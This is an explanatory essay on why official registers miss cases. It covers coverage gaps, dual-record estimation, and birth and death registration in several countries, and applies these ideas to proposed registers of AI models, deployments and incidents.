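# Why registration systems miss what they are meant to count, and what this means for AI registries

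## What a register counts and how its gaps are measured

A register is an official list that should include every member of a defined class, such as every birth in a country, every company or every clinical trial. Some registers are old, such as Brazil's civil registry, created by a law of 1874, while those for artificial intelligence are only now taking shape. Hardly any are complete, and the list itself seldom shows how much is missing. In 2025 the news outlet CalMatters reported that nearly 200 California state bodies had declared no "high-risk" automated decision systems. The next annual edition of the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* listed six in use. One was COMPAS, a program that assesses prisoners, which the corrections department was already using when it declared none.

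### Coverage and the three gaps

A register's *coverage* is the share of the things it is meant to count that are in it. If a town has 1,000 businesses and 600 of them are on the business register, coverage is 60%. Demographers usually call this completeness. The United Nations' *Handbook on Civil Registration and Vital Statistics Systems* (2018) instead uses "coverage" for the population to which the registration law applies, and notes that earlier writers used the two terms interchangeably. Standards for a good register also vary. Moriyama, in *Measurement of Birth and Death Registration Completeness*, cites a UN criterion under which 90% counts as complete, while the World Bank's *Goal 17* describes a development indicator with thresholds of 100% for births and 80% for deaths.

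A plain count gives a corner shop the same weight as a steelworks. *Weighted coverage* gives large or dangerous items more weight, for instance based on an AI model's number of users or the computing power used to build it. Suppose ten models exist and the two largest account for 90% of the computing power. A register that lists only those two has 20% coverage but 90% weighted coverage, while one that lists only the other eight has 80% coverage but 10% weighted coverage.

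A register can also contain *stale entries*, which stay on the list after the thing they record has ended or changed, as when a company stops trading and nobody tells the registrar. Stale entries make a register look more complete than it is. If the town's register lists 200 closed businesses as well as the 600 operating ones, dividing its 800 entries by the town's 1,000 operating businesses gives 80%, but only 60% of those businesses are registered.

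A register can miss cases in three ways. The *scope gap* is the real cases that the legal definition leaves out. California's definition covers six areas of life, including housing and criminal justice, but not tax systems, and the law exempts courts and local governments. The *recognition gap* is the cases inside the definition that the responsible party does not recognize, or does not admit, as covered. California leaves each agency to decide whether its own systems qualify. The *filing gap* is the cases that the responsible party knows are covered but does not file, or files too late to be useful. The United Nations' *Principles and recommendations for a vital statistics system* (2013) gives a simple test for lateness, which compares the delay between an event and its registration with the delay that the law allows.

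The scope gap is the easiest of these to forget, because official figures often start from the legal definition. A register can then reach 100% even if the law covers almost nothing. The UN's completeness measure has this property, since it divides registered events by the events in the population that the system is supposed to serve. The scope gap matters a great deal for AI but rarely matters much for births, because nearly everyone agrees on what a birth is.

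The three gaps multiply:

coverage = share within scope × share recognised × share filed

Suppose a register's legal definition covers 80% of real cases. The people responsible recognise 70% of those cases as covered, and they file 90% of the ones they recognise. Of 1,000 real cases, 800 fall under the law, 560 are recognised and 504 are registered. Coverage is the product of the three rates, 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 50%. The register misses about half of the real cases even though people file 90% of those they know they must.

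This multiplication is exact, even if the steps are not independent, provided that each share is calculated only from the cases that survived the step before. A filing rate of 90% among known registrants does not cover the cases that nobody recognised. The chain also indicates where effort would raise coverage most. In the example, perfect filing would raise coverage from 50% to 56%, which is the most an inspectorate could achieve by chasing only known non-filers. Perfect recognition, with the filing rate unchanged, would raise it to 72%.

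All the coverage estimates for AI registers in later sections come from this chain. Each share gets a low, a central and a high value, each based on a measurement of something comparable, often in another field. Choosing these values takes judgement, and modest uncertainty about each share produces large uncertainty about coverage. If every share in the example could be ten percentage points higher or lower, coverage could be anywhere from 34% to 72%.

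### Why anyone registers

The chain locates the losses without explaining them. For someone who knows of a duty to register, the decision comes down to a rough sum. Registering pays if

B + p × F > c + L

where B is the benefit of being on the register, p the chance that the authorities detect a non-registrant, F the fine, c the one-off cost of registering, and L the present value of the lasting obligations that registration brings, such as taxes, inspections and yearly returns.

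In an invented example, the benefit is $50, the chance of detection 5%, the fine $2,000, the one-off cost $40 and the lasting obligations $300. The left side is then $150 and the right side $340, so the business does not register. Making registration free lowers the right side only to $300, so the business still stays off the register. Doubling the fine raises the left side to $250, which is still less than $340. With the original fine, detection would have to rise from 5% to nearly 15% for the business to gain by registering.

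The model is crude, because people misjudge the chance of detection and some obey the law without weighing the consequences. It applies most directly to the filing gap, since someone who has never heard of the duty makes no choice about it. But heavy, lasting obligations also affect recognition, because they give an organisation a reason to read the definition narrowly, and a reasoned claim that the duty does not apply is much safer than an open refusal to file. Tougher duties may therefore reduce the number of recognised cases while the filing rate appears unchanged.

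A *gatekeeper* raises B. The term covers any third party, such as a school, a journal or an app store, that refuses something valuable to anyone who is not registered. Moriyama reports that in some countries late birth registrations jump when parents find that they need proof of age to enrol a child in school. In the invented example, a gatekeeper who controls something worth $400 makes registering worthwhile without any change in fines or inspections. But a gatekeeper prompts people to register only when they reach it. A child whose parents register at school age was missing from the register for years, so anyone who used it to plan vaccinations had the wrong number of children.

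*Third-party notification* goes further by having someone other than the person concerned report the event, as when a hospital reports a birth. If the report itself creates the entry, the person's own incentives no longer matter. If it only alerts the registrar, it raises the chance of detecting non-registration towards certainty. The notifier has incentives too, but a hospital reports births routinely and has little to gain from hiding one.

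Brazil uses both arrangements for deaths. When someone dies in a health facility, the staff notify the health ministry's mortality system and give the family a copy of the death declaration. The family must take it to the civil registry to get the certificate that permits burial. *Estimating completeness of national and subnational death reporting in Brazil* (Costa, Montenegro and colleagues, 2020) linked the two lists and estimated that, nationally, the ministry's included 98% of all deaths and the registry's 95%. But in the state of Maranhão in 2016, the figures were 94% and 72%. The registry's list was also much less complete for young children and for deaths outside health facilities, while the ministry's completeness varied little. These results fit the idea that professionals report more consistently than families who must go to a registry, but the comparison is not a clean experiment,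 because the two systems differ in other ways and doctors do not attend every death at home.

### Estimating what is on neither list

Calculating a percentage such as Brazil's 98% requires an estimate of all deaths, including those that nobody recorded. The *dual-record estimate* uses two independent lists and the overlap between them. Biologists used the idea first, to count wild animals. They mark and release one catch, then count the marked animals in the next. Statisticians in the United States applied the method to the 1950 census, according to *Dual system estimation using mixed effects loglinear models* (Hammond, Smith and van der Heijden, 2025).

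The founding paper for births and deaths is Sekar and Deming's *On a Method of Estimating Birth and Death Rates* (1949). *Estimating Hidden Events* (Hazra, 2015) describes their test at Singur, a rural district near Calcutta. In February 1947 investigators went from house to house asking about births and deaths in 1945 and 1946, and the researchers matched the answers against the registrar's list. The survey and the register each contained events that the other lacked, and the estimated total was larger than the count from either.

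The reasoning takes two steps. If the survey is independent of the register, then the events in the survey are a fair sample of all events, at least as regards registration. So the share of surveyed events that are also on the register should equal the register's share of all events. Write n1 for the number on the register, n2 for the number in the survey, m for the number on both and N for the unknown total. Then m / n2 = n1 / N, and therefore

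N = n1 × n2 / m

If 800 births are on the register, 700 are in the survey and 600 are in both, N is 800 × 700 / 600, or about 933. The register's coverage is 800 / 933, or 86%.

| | In the survey | Not in the survey | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the register | 600 | 200 | 800 |
| Not on the register | 100 | 33 (estimated) | 133 |
| Total | 700 | 233 | 933 |

The 33 births missing from both the register and the survey are the only ones nobody can observe. We get 33 by multiplying the 200 births found only on the register by the 100 found only in the survey, then dividing by the 600 found in both. Hazra's formula for the standard error of the total gives about 7 here, for a 95% interval of roughly 919 to 947.

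*Completeness and reliability of mortality data in Viet Nam* compared two sets of local death registers in two provinces, one with 1,335 deaths and the other with 1,231, and matched 1,099 of them. That implies about 1,495 deaths in all, of which the larger list covered 89.3%. Coverage in individual communes ranged from 72% to 100%. The method is also used outside public health. Hazra describes Douglas Eckberg's study of murders in South Carolina in 1877 and 1878, which found that the state archives lacked at least 58% of them and the main newspaper at least 30%. Current work, such as *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026), applies more elaborate versions to deaths in the Gaza conflict.

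Everything depends on the assumptions. Hammond and colleagues list five:

- The population is closed, so nothing enters or leaves it between the two counts.
- The matching between the lists is perfect.
- On at least one of the lists, every case has the same chance of inclusion.
- Inclusion on one list does not depend on inclusion on the other.
- Neither list contains entries that do not belong there.

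The assumption that the two lists are independent causes the most trouble, and the UN handbook says it may never hold in practice. It fails if the compilers of both lists gather information in the same way, if one list feeds the other, or if some cases are harder than others for anyone to find. A survey could feed the register if an interviewer's visit prompts a family to register, so Moriyama advises survey organisers to keep the purpose of the study even from their own interviewers.

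The direction of the error is usually predictable. When cases on one list are more likely than others to be on the second, the overlap m is too large, so the estimated total N is too small and the estimated coverage too high. *A comparison of death recording by health centres and civil registration* warns that, in studies of mortality in developing countries, the true total may be well above the estimate when the lists are strongly dependent.

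Suppose there are 1,200 births, 900 in a town and 300 in remote hamlets. The register records 80% of the town's births and the survey finds 70%. In the hamlets, the register records 20% and the survey finds 10%. In total, the register has 780 births, the survey has 660, and 510 appear in both. The formula estimates 1,009 births and 77% coverage, but the true figures are 1,200 and 65%. The estimate is wrong because the register and the survey were both more likely to miss births in the hamlets, even though neither copied from the other.

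Sekar and Deming's remedy was to divide the data into small groups of similar cases, estimate each group separately and add the results. In the example, this gives the correct figures of 900 for the town and 300 for the hamlets. Costa and colleagues did the equivalent for Brazil with a regression on age, sex, place of death and other traits, and estimated that only 1,929 of about 1.33 million deaths in 2016 were on neither list. Grouping cannot help with cases that have no chance of appearing on either list, because they do not affect the overlap.

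Missed matches bias the estimate the other way. If clerks fail to link 60 of the 600 true pairs in the first example, perhaps because of misspelt names, the estimated total rises from 933 to 1,037 and coverage falls from 86% to 77%. Moriyama notes that stricter matching rules produce fewer matches. Stale entries on the register also raise the estimated total, though they don't change coverage if it is calculated as the matched share of the survey (600 / 700). According to the UN handbook, the biases from dependence, from events outside the area or period and from matching errors tend to offset one another, but this offers little reassurance to anyone who cannot tell how large each bias is.

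The estimate is also unreliable when the lists are short. If seven cases are only on the register, six are only in the survey and one is on both, the formula estimates that 42 cases are on neither. A common correction, the Chapman estimator, adds one to the overlap before dividing, which lowers the estimate to 21. With numbers this small, the estimate gives an order of magnitude at best.

### What the AI registers would list

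Governments and researchers have set up or proposed registers for three different things in AI: models, uses and harmful events. A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model, able to write, program and answer questions on almost anything, that is among the most capable of its time. Laws usually identify these models by their *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train them, with thresholds at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. Few companies can afford training on that scale. A register of frontier models is therefore a short list of very large models, and a single omission can matter more than all the other entries, so weighted coverage is the natural measure.

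A *deployment* is an AI system that a particular organisation puts to a particular use, such as a hospital's system for sorting X-rays or an employer's system for ranking job applicants. California's six systems are deployments. One model can underlie thousands of deployments, run by organisations that may not think of themselves as users of AI, so counting them is like counting small businesses. No one knows the total. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) notes that outsiders rarely know how many people use a given system or how many decisions it automates.

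An *AI incident* is an event in which an AI system caused harm or came close to it. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) describes the AI Incident Database, a public collection of such cases, as using roughly this definition. Laws define the term differently, mostly more narrowly. Like births and deaths, incidents are events, so an inspector cannot find them later unless somebody recorded them. At present, journalists usually make that record. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) notes that because incident databases depend on media coverage, they miss unreported cases and contain too many from large, English-speaking companies. Two databases built from the news also break the independence rule, so a large overlap between them would be weak evidence that either is nearly complete.

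Even the growth of such a database is hard to interpret because, as Mengesha and colleagues point out, the number of recorded incidents depends on how often AI does harm, how widely people use it, and how readily they report the harm. The unit of counting also varies, since some entries in the AI Incident Database represent one person's injury and others represent hundreds of separate cases.

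## Births: what gets a child registered

Most governments have had a procedure for recording births for decades. Yet UNICEF's *The Right Start in Life* (2024) estimates that only 77% of the world's children under five are registered, leaving about 150 million who are not. Another 55 million are registered, according to their caregivers, but have no birth certificate.

| Region | Registered, under five | Registered, under one | Unregistered under-fives |
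|---|---|---|---|
| Europe and Northern America | 100% | 100% | none |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 95% | 90% | 2 million |
| Eastern and South-Eastern Asia | 94% | 86% | 7 million |
| Northern Africa and Western Asia | 86% | 83% | 8 million |
| Central and Southern Asia | 78% | 73% | 42 million |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 51% | 46% | 90 million |
| Oceania without Australia and New Zealand | 26% | 23% | 1 million |
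| World | 77% | 71% | 150 million |

The rates for infants are lower probably because many families register a child only after its first birthday. The world figure was 63% around 2008, but progress has slowed. It would have to be five times faster to meet the United Nations goal of registering every child by 2030.

These figures are less accurate than they look. Where official records are unreliable, UNICEF depends on household surveys, and some parents think that telling a priest or a village chief counts as registration. Others mistake a vaccination card for a birth certificate.

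### From birth to certificate

Registering a birth usually takes four steps. A clinic, midwife or village chief notifies the registrar of the birth. A parent then declares it, and the registrar enters it in the register and issues a certificate. In most systems the notification is only a check, and the registrar cannot create a legal record without a parent's declaration.

Sanga, Kabadi and colleagues, in *Decentralization of birth registration to Local Government in Tanzania*, measured the losses along this path in two districts, Dodoma and Kibaha, for births from 2012 to 2016. For every 100 births, health workers sent about 68 notifications and registrars issued 24 certificates. In Kibaha, most of the losses came after notification. Health workers there sent slightly more notifications than the estimated number of births, perhaps because mothers came from outside the district to give birth,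 but only 36% of births led to a certificate. Most births outside health facilities were lost before notification. Across the two districts, health workers sent notifications for 6% of these births, and fewer than 1% led to a certificate.

To get a certificate after a birth had been notified, parents had to travel to the district headquarters, and the trip was often long and expensive. *Integrating the Under 5 Birth Registration System*, by PATH, a non-profit health organisation that works on Tanzania's records, reports that parents also put off the trip, lost the notification card or did not know about certificates. The World Bank's *Incentives for Improving Birth Registration Coverage* (2018), a review of 42 studies and reports, found that in some countries the certificate takes weeks or months to prepare and parents may have to go back several times to collect it.

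Many governments charge extra for late registration to encourage parents to register on time. But only families that register pay this fee, unlike the fine F in the earlier sum, so after the deadline it makes registering more expensive.

Other families lack the documents that registrars require. Some registrars ask for the parents' own birth certificates, so parents who were never registered may be unable to register their children. Others ask for a marriage certificate or insist that the father be present, which excludes many single mothers. The World Bank also reports that some countries refuse to register the children of refugees, asylum seekers or other non-citizens without permanent residence. This is one of the few scope gaps that matter for births.

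In 51 countries with data, 53% of the mothers and other carers of unregistered children told interviewers that they did not know how to register a birth, while the other 47% did know. This is a rough guide to how many did not recognise the duty and how many recognised it but did not file, though a parent can know of the duty without knowing the procedure. In a rural part of Kenya where awareness was high, about 70% of parents in one survey gave no specific reason for not having registered their children. The researchers concluded that parents had weighed the trouble against the benefit and decided not to register.

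Rehema, a Tanzanian mother of seven whom UNICEF interviewed, had put off registration because of the cost. Her eldest child got a certificate, with a friend's help, because a college required one. Years later, she registered two of the youngest at a free event she had seen on a poster at her health centre. Policymakers would like to know whether adding a benefit, such as access to college, or lowering the cost works better in general.

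### Cash, fees and benefits

The best evidence comes from a randomised trial in Manicaland, a poor farming province in eastern Zimbabwe. In *Effects of Unconditional and Conditional Cash Transfers on Child Health and Development in Zimbabwe*, Robertson, Mushati and colleagues (2013) divided each of ten sites into three clusters and drew lots to decide which would get unconditional cash, which would get cash with conditions, and which would get no cash. All 4,043 households had children and some further disadvantage, such as extreme poverty, an orphan to care for or a chronically ill member.

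*Effects of cash transfers on Children's health and social protection* (Crea, Reynolds and colleagues, 2015) describes two groups of households that were offered cash, one of them with conditions. Every two months, households in both groups could collect $18, plus $4 per child for up to three children. Those in the group with conditions had to apply within three months for a birth certificate for every child under 18, keep vaccinations up to date, send the children to school and attend parenting classes.

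After a year, the share of under-fives with a birth certificate had risen by 16.4 percentage points more in the group given cash with conditions than in the control group, which got no cash (95% interval 7.8 to 25.0). With unconditional cash, the extra rise was 1.5 points (−7.1 to 10.1). School attendance ended up about seven points higher in both cash groups than in the control group, so unconditional cash did change families' behaviour, but it had no detectable effect on registration.

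Both payments made the trip to the registry easier to afford, and only the conditional payment made registration itself worth more. The result therefore suggests that parents of young children lacked a reason to register more than they lacked the bus fare. I would not push this too far. <br>

Staff who monitored the conditions also reminded families about certificates and sometimes helped them apply, so the effect did not come from money alone. The interval for unconditional cash includes gains of up to ten points.

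Crea and colleagues found that registration among children aged 6 to 17 rose from 74% to 89% in families given cash with conditions, from 77% to 86% in families given cash without conditions, and from 76% to 82% in a control group given no cash. The World Bank cites the first two changes as gains of 15 and 9 percentage points. Subtracting the control group's 6-point rise leaves gains of about 9 and 3 points. Both effects were statistically significant after adjustment for family circumstances, but the analysis included only 5,331 of the 8,797 eligible children, and more of the missing children were from the control group.

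The evidence on fees is weaker, because governments that abolish a fee usually make other changes at the same time. Ghana lengthened the period of free registration, but it also sent out mobile teams and combined registration with health campaigns. The World Bank points to health care in sub-Saharan Africa, where removing charges raised the use of services by between 17% and 80%. That comparison probably overstates the effect of removing registration fees, because a clinic visit helps a sick person immediately, while a birth certificate may be of no use for years.

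Studies of benefits that require a certificate report larger changes, mostly from simple before-and-after comparisons. In Brazil the share of births that went unregistered fell from 27.1% in 1998 to 6.7% in 2012. Bolsa Família, a cash programme that required identity papers, began in 2003 and eventually reached about a quarter of the population. But Brazil had also made registration free for everyone, and the national figures cannot separate the effects of the two policies. Robert Brill's work on Brazilian benefit claimants provides stronger evidence. The larger the benefit, the more likely claimants were to have obtained their identity document within the 90 days before they enrolled. Brill did not claim to have proved causation, but people who get their papers just before enrolling probably do so to claim the benefit.

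The World Bank credits South Africa's Child Support Grant with much of a rise in birth registration from 21% in 1992 to 84% in 2012. It presents these as national rates, although the title of the underlying study refers to a single rural area, Agincourt. The period also includes the end of apartheid, so other changes may have contributed. In Nepal, 90% of children in areas with a child grant were registered, against 42% nationally, but the areas may have differed before the grant began. Overall, the World Bank estimates that financial incentives add 10% to 20% to registration. The Zimbabwean result falls in that range, and it is the one I trust most.

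### Moving the registrar into the clinic

Tanzania tried to remove most of the expense and effort of registering a birth in one reform. Starting with a pilot in Dar es Salaam in 2012, the government turned health facilities and ward offices (local government offices below the district level) into registration points. Previously, clinics only notified the registrar of a birth. Now a worker at either place fills in the form, writes out the certificate by hand and sends the details to a central database by mobile phone. Parents pay nothing and make one visit.

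Sanga and colleagues compared two districts that adopted this system, Mbozi in 2013 and Iringa in 2016, with Dodoma and Kibaha, which kept the old one. Registration points in the two reformed districts increased from 2 to 140. The table gives the share of births registered within twelve months.

| District | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iringa (reform in 2016) | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 17% | 67% |
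| Mbozi (reform in 2013) | 15% | 36% | 19% | 13% | 53% |
| Dodoma (no reform) | 15% | 17% | 21% | 15% | 12% |
| Kibaha (no reform) | 22% | 27% | 34% | 30% | 21% |

Registration jumped in each reformed district in the year of the reform, but not in the other two districts. The researchers did not choose the districts at random, and Iringa is entirely urban, so the size of the effect elsewhere is uncertain. The figures for 2016 are also too low, especially in Dodoma and Kibaha, because the researchers extracted the data early in 2017, before many children born in 2016 had turned one.

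Clinics register births routinely only while their staff are trained and have working equipment. In Mbozi, the registration rate fell below its pre-reform level within two years, even though the registration points were still there. It recovered in 2016 after the registration agency, with UNICEF's support, retrained staff, ran awareness campaigns and supplied better devices for uploading records.

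Early publicity from U-Report Tanzania, a UNICEF-backed messaging platform, reported that registration of under-fives in the Iringa and Njombe regions had risen from 10.3% to over 95% within four weeks of the launch. That matches the campaign's count of 220,000 registrations against its target of 230,000 children. But Sanga and colleagues, who estimated births from census data, put registration at 60% for children born in Iringa's main town between 2012 and 2016. The areas differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the campaign's target undercounted the children.

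The reform helped least where no professional was present at the birth. In the reformed districts, 68% of births in health facilities were registered, but only 20% of births elsewhere. Tanzania also gave parents five years instead of 90 days to register a birth, which helps them avoid late fees but also lets them delay. Even so, UNICEF reports that national registration of under-fives rose from 26% in 2016 to over 60% in 2022, as the system spread across the mainland.

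Notifiers also need a reason to take part. In 2002 Brazil offered hospitals R$5 (then about $1.72) for each birth registered, but the offer failed. Many hospitals had too few births for the payments to cover the cost of a registration desk, and in some states only 10% of maternity wards got a registrar. Legislators who want cloud providers to report large AI training runs would face similar questions about who bears the cost and whether a report registers the run or only alerts the registry to it.

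### How the United States reached 98%

Massachusetts passed the first American registration law in 1842, but registration became nearly complete only in the 1960s. According to *Revising Infant Mortality Rates for the Early 20th Century United States* (Eriksson, Niemesh and Thomasson, 2017), states ran registration, so in 1915 the Census Bureau set up a "birth registration area" of ten states and the District of Columbia. To join, a state had to pass an adequate law and show that it registered at least 90% of births. Texas completed the area by joining in 1933.

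The Bureau's entry tests made registration look more complete than it was. The Bureau collected names of newborn children from postmasters, newspapers, church records and death registers, then looked for their birth certificates. Children on such lists tended to have urban, educated and wealthier parents, who were also more likely to register a birth. One official found that every child on a postmaster's list was registered, then learned that the postmaster had got the names from the local registrar. From the mid-1920s the Bureau posted cards to households instead, but families with unregistered children were less likely to return them. Both methods broke the dual-record estimate's rule that the two records be independent.

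The Bureau also did little about states whose registration got worse. Michigan had one retest in sixteen years. The Bureau expelled only Rhode Island, in 1919, and South Carolina, in 1925, and readmitted both within three years.

The 1940 census allowed a much better test. Enumerators filled in a special card for every baby born in the previous four months, and the Bureau searched the state files for a certificate to match each card and each recorded infant death. It found certificates for 92.5% of births. The rate was 94% for white children and 82% for black children. For births in hospitals it was 98.5%, compared with 86.1% for births elsewhere. Sixteen states were below 90%, the standard each had supposedly met to join. These figures may be somewhat high, since families the census missed were probably also less likely to have registered their babies.

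The missing births also made infant mortality look too high, because the rate is the number of infant deaths divided by the number of births. Eriksson and colleagues re-estimated births from later censuses and put black infant mortality in 1915 at 11.1%, compared with the published figure of 18.9%. As registration improved, the published rate fell partly because officials were counting a larger share of births. It dropped by 11.2 percentage points between 1915 and 1940, while the revised rate dropped by 4.9.

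The Bureau repeated the test in 1950, using births from January to March. Shapiro and Schachter, in *Birth Registration Completeness*, report that the overall rate had reached 97.8%, with 99.4% for hospital births and 88.1% for the rest. Neither rate had risen much since 1940. What had changed was where women gave birth, because the share of births in hospitals had gone from about half to seven-eighths. If the 1940 rates had stayed the same in both places, this shift alone would have raised the total:

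0.864 × 98.5% + 0.136 × 86.1% ≈ 96.8%

That is 4.3 of the 5.3 points gained, or about four-fifths. The calculation assumes that hospitals caused the higher registration among families who switched to them, but some of those families might have registered anyway. In Utah, registration of births outside hospitals fell from 93% to 73% over the decade, which suggests that the families who switched were already more likely to register than those who didn't. But the hospital rate rose from 98.5% to 99.4% even as hospitals took in a much broader group of mothers, which is hard to explain unless hospital staff were responsible for much of the registration. Registration also differed little between white and non-white babies born in the same kind of place, so most of the overall difference between them came from unequal access to hospitals.

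The war also gave people more reasons to get a birth certificate. Defence employers asked for proof of citizenship, ration offices often wanted a birth record before issuing a newborn's ration book, and servicemen often needed their children's certificates to claim family allowances. Shapiro and Schachter believed that this made young adults more aware of registration, though they could not measure how large the effect was. Some southern states also checked whether midwives were filing certificates. Health workers gave pregnant women postcards to send in after the birth, and officials followed up when no certificate arrived.

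### When the unregistered child is turned away

When gatekeepers such as schools and aid programmes demand a birth certificate, children without one lose the schooling or the money, though they had no say in whether they were registered. The World Bank accepts that such rules can keep out the families who most need help, particularly where the registry is hard to reach. The Zimbabwean data indicate that children who have lost their mother, or both parents, would be among those kept out. Crea and colleagues found that these children's odds of being registered were about three-quarters lower than those of children with both parents living.

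The usual response is that services that require a birth certificate should register children who lack one instead of turning them away. Colombia had registry officers present when families enrolled in its cash programme, Familias en Acción. About 97% of children in the programme had certificates, compared with 92% of other children. UNICEF also asks schools and aid programmes to find unregistered children and refer them to the registrar.

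The Manicaland trial offers a second answer, because it required families to apply for a certificate within three months, not to have one already. Families could join the programme with unregistered children and still have a strong reason to register them. *Acceptability of conditions in a community-led cash transfer programme* reports that community members consulted before the trial generally favoured conditions, though people at a public meeting may not speak for the households most likely to fail them. An application rule also works only if families can reach a registry that will accept the papers they have. Where the registrar insists on a dead parent's birth certificate, having three months to apply does not help a family that cannot produce one.

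## Deaths: who needs the certificate and who gains from delay

Adair, Mikkelsen and colleagues estimate in *Assessing the policy utility of routine mortality statistics* (2023) that governments recorded 70% of the world's 55 million deaths in 2019. The same team, which includes a World Health Organization (WHO) researcher, covered births in a companion study, *Global analysis of birth statistics from civil registration and vital statistics systems* (Adair, Badr and colleagues, 2023).

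| WHO region | Deaths in official statistics | Births in official statistics | Under-fives registered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 15% | 20% | 49% |
| Eastern Mediterranean | 50% | 52% | 69% |
| South-East Asia | 69% | 73% | 88% |
| Western Pacific | 82% | 90% | 90% |
| Americas | 95% | 95% | 97% |
| Europe | 99% | 97% | 97% |
| World | 70% | 63% | 77% |

Deaths are best compared with births using official statistics, which cover only events that national authorities compiled and made available. The figures for under-fives include children whose parents registered them years late. In the official statistics, Europe is the only region with higher coverage of deaths than of births. The world totals, 70% for deaths and 63% for births, are misleading because the countries with the weakest registers have young populations, with many births and relatively few deaths. If deaths were spread across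 the regions in the same proportions as births, the world figure for deaths would be about 60%.

The African figure may understate what local registrars hold. Nine African countries, including Senegal and Mali, register at least three-quarters of young children, but the team could find no national birth statistics for them. Some registered deaths probably never reach the statistics office either. The team also found no recent death data for 38 countries, so their deaths add nothing to the 70%. The estimates in WHO's fact sheet *Civil registration and vital statistics* are lower still, at 10% for Africa, with nearly 40% of the world's deaths unregistered. Macdonald (2026), in *Can Africa’s new CRVS decade close the death registration gap?*, reports that African governments now have a strategy for 2026 to 2036 that aims for 80%.

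### What a death certificate is for

Ghana has registered about 75% of its under-fives. *Completeness of death registration in Ghana* (Agyei-Asabere, Bawah and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 29% of deaths are registered, although the colonial government began registering them in 1888. Parents need a birth certificate to enrol a child in school and to get a passport or national identity card, so nearly every family eventually has a use for one. Relatives need a death certificate to claim a pension, settle an estate or remarry. When a farmer dies with no pension and no formal estate, the family may have no use for the certificate. In the sum from the first section, B is then close to zero, and even a small fee or a short journey is enough to put people off.

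Requiring a death certificate for burial could change that, because almost every family needs a cemetery within days. Ghanaian law has this requirement. Agyei-Asabere and colleagues put death registration at 70% in Greater Accra, where local authorities enforce the rule strictly, and at 8% in the Oti region. They describe enforcement in rural areas as inconsistent.

Burial permits can't explain all of that difference. Greater Accra is also richer and almost entirely urban, and it has most of the country's pathologists, who typically issue the medical certificate that every registration requires. A family elsewhere may have to pay for that certificate and deal with a coroner. Muslim families in Ghana bury their dead within 24 hours, often before they could get any paperwork. Registering a death is free for two weeks at most, compared with a year for a birth.

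Inheritance and insurance prompt families to register a death later than burial does, since a family may not need proof of death until it tries to sell the land. India gives relatives 21 days to register a death. Since October 1, 2026, anyone who applies more than two years late has also needed a magistrate's order, according to The New Indian Express' *Delayed birth, death registrations to face stricter scrutiny* (2026). The rule may deter fraud, but it has the same drawback as late fees for births.

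### Whose deaths go unregistered

The best evidence on individual deaths comes from India's National Family Health Survey of 2019–2021. Interviewers asked households whether anyone had died since 2016 and, if so, whether the family had registered the death. Saikia, Kumar and Das (2022), in *Death registration coverage 2019–2021, India*, analysed the answers for 84,390 deaths and found that families had registered 70.8% of them.

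| Group | Deaths registered |
|---|---|
| Aged under 5 | 34.7% |
| Aged 35–49 | 79.9% |
| Aged 65 and over | 72.0% |
| Male | 74.6% |
| Female | 65.7% |
| Urban | 83.3% |
| Rural | 65.9% |
| Poorest fifth of households | 51.7% |
| Richest fifth of households | 87.1% |

The age pattern fits the incentives. Adults of working age are the most likely to leave a job, an insurance policy or dependants with a claim, while a small child leaves nothing to inherit. Saikia and colleagues suggest this explanation, along with the stigma of a child's death.

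In Ghana the gap for children is far wider. The register for 2022 contains 407 deaths of under-fives, while households in the 2021 census reported 10,717 in the previous twelve months. Money is only part of the reason. Custom discourages bereaved mothers from mourning a child openly, and Agyei-Asabere and colleagues add that health workers may leave stillbirths and newborn deaths unrecorded because they fear blame and investigation. Third-party notification is less reliable here because reporting a baby's death may harm the clinic where it happened.

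In *Who gets counted?*, Verma, Kamal and colleagues (2025) used the same Indian survey to ask why families register women's deaths less often than men's. The poorest fifth of households registered 57% of men's deaths and 44% of women's, while the richest fifth registered 89% and 85%. States where far fewer women than men own land or a home also tend to have a large gap in death registration, though Himachal Pradesh has a large gap in land ownership and a small one in registration.

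This is only indirect support for the idea that families register deaths in order to transfer property, because the ownership figures describe living adults in each state and nobody asked whether the women who died had owned property. Verma and colleagues also tested whether women's deaths go unregistered because the women who die are poorer or more rural than the men. For ages 15 to 59, these differences explained almost none of the nine-point gap, so families in similar circumstances were less likely to register a woman's death than a man's.

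Registration systems are also more likely to miss deaths at home, as in Brazil, because no hospital reports them. About 60% of deaths in low- and middle-income countries happen outside hospitals, according to Adair and colleagues.

### Estimating completeness without a second list

Indian officials put death registration at 92% in 2019, far above the survey's 70.8%. The gap may exist partly because the survey started earlier and some relatives did not know whether anyone had registered the death. The official rate also depends on how many deaths are expected. Officials divided 7.64 million registered deaths by an expected 8.30 million, but *Examining contextual factors contributing to differentials in COVID-19 mortality* puts the annual total at about 10 million, which would make the rate 76%. The official report for 2024 again records near-universal registration, according to Outlook India's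 *India Registered Over 2.5 Crore Births In 2024* (2026).

A dual-record estimate would help settle the matter, but matching individual records is slow and expensive. *Estimating the completeness of death registration* (Adair and Lopez, 2018) proposed a quicker method that needs only one list and a few facts about the population. Adair and colleagues used it for most of the death figures in the first table.

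The starting point is the number of registered deaths per 1,000 people. A low number is ambiguous, since it can mean a poor register or a young, healthy population. Some Gulf states register very few deaths per 1,000 people and miss hardly any. Adair and Lopez separate the two cases with the share of people over 65 and the death rate of young children, which surveys can measure fairly well by asking mothers about their births. They fitted the following equation to 2,451 yearly observations from 110 countries:

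ln(C / (1 − C)) = 29.37 − 0.0177R² + 0.6375R − 13.89A − 1.114 ln(q) + 2.206K − 0.0174Y

C is completeness, R the number of registered deaths per 1,000 people, A the share of people aged 65 and over, q the probability of dying before age five, K the completeness of registration for under-fives and Y the calendar year. More registered deaths raise the estimate of C. An older population or higher child mortality lowers it, because there should then be more deaths to register.

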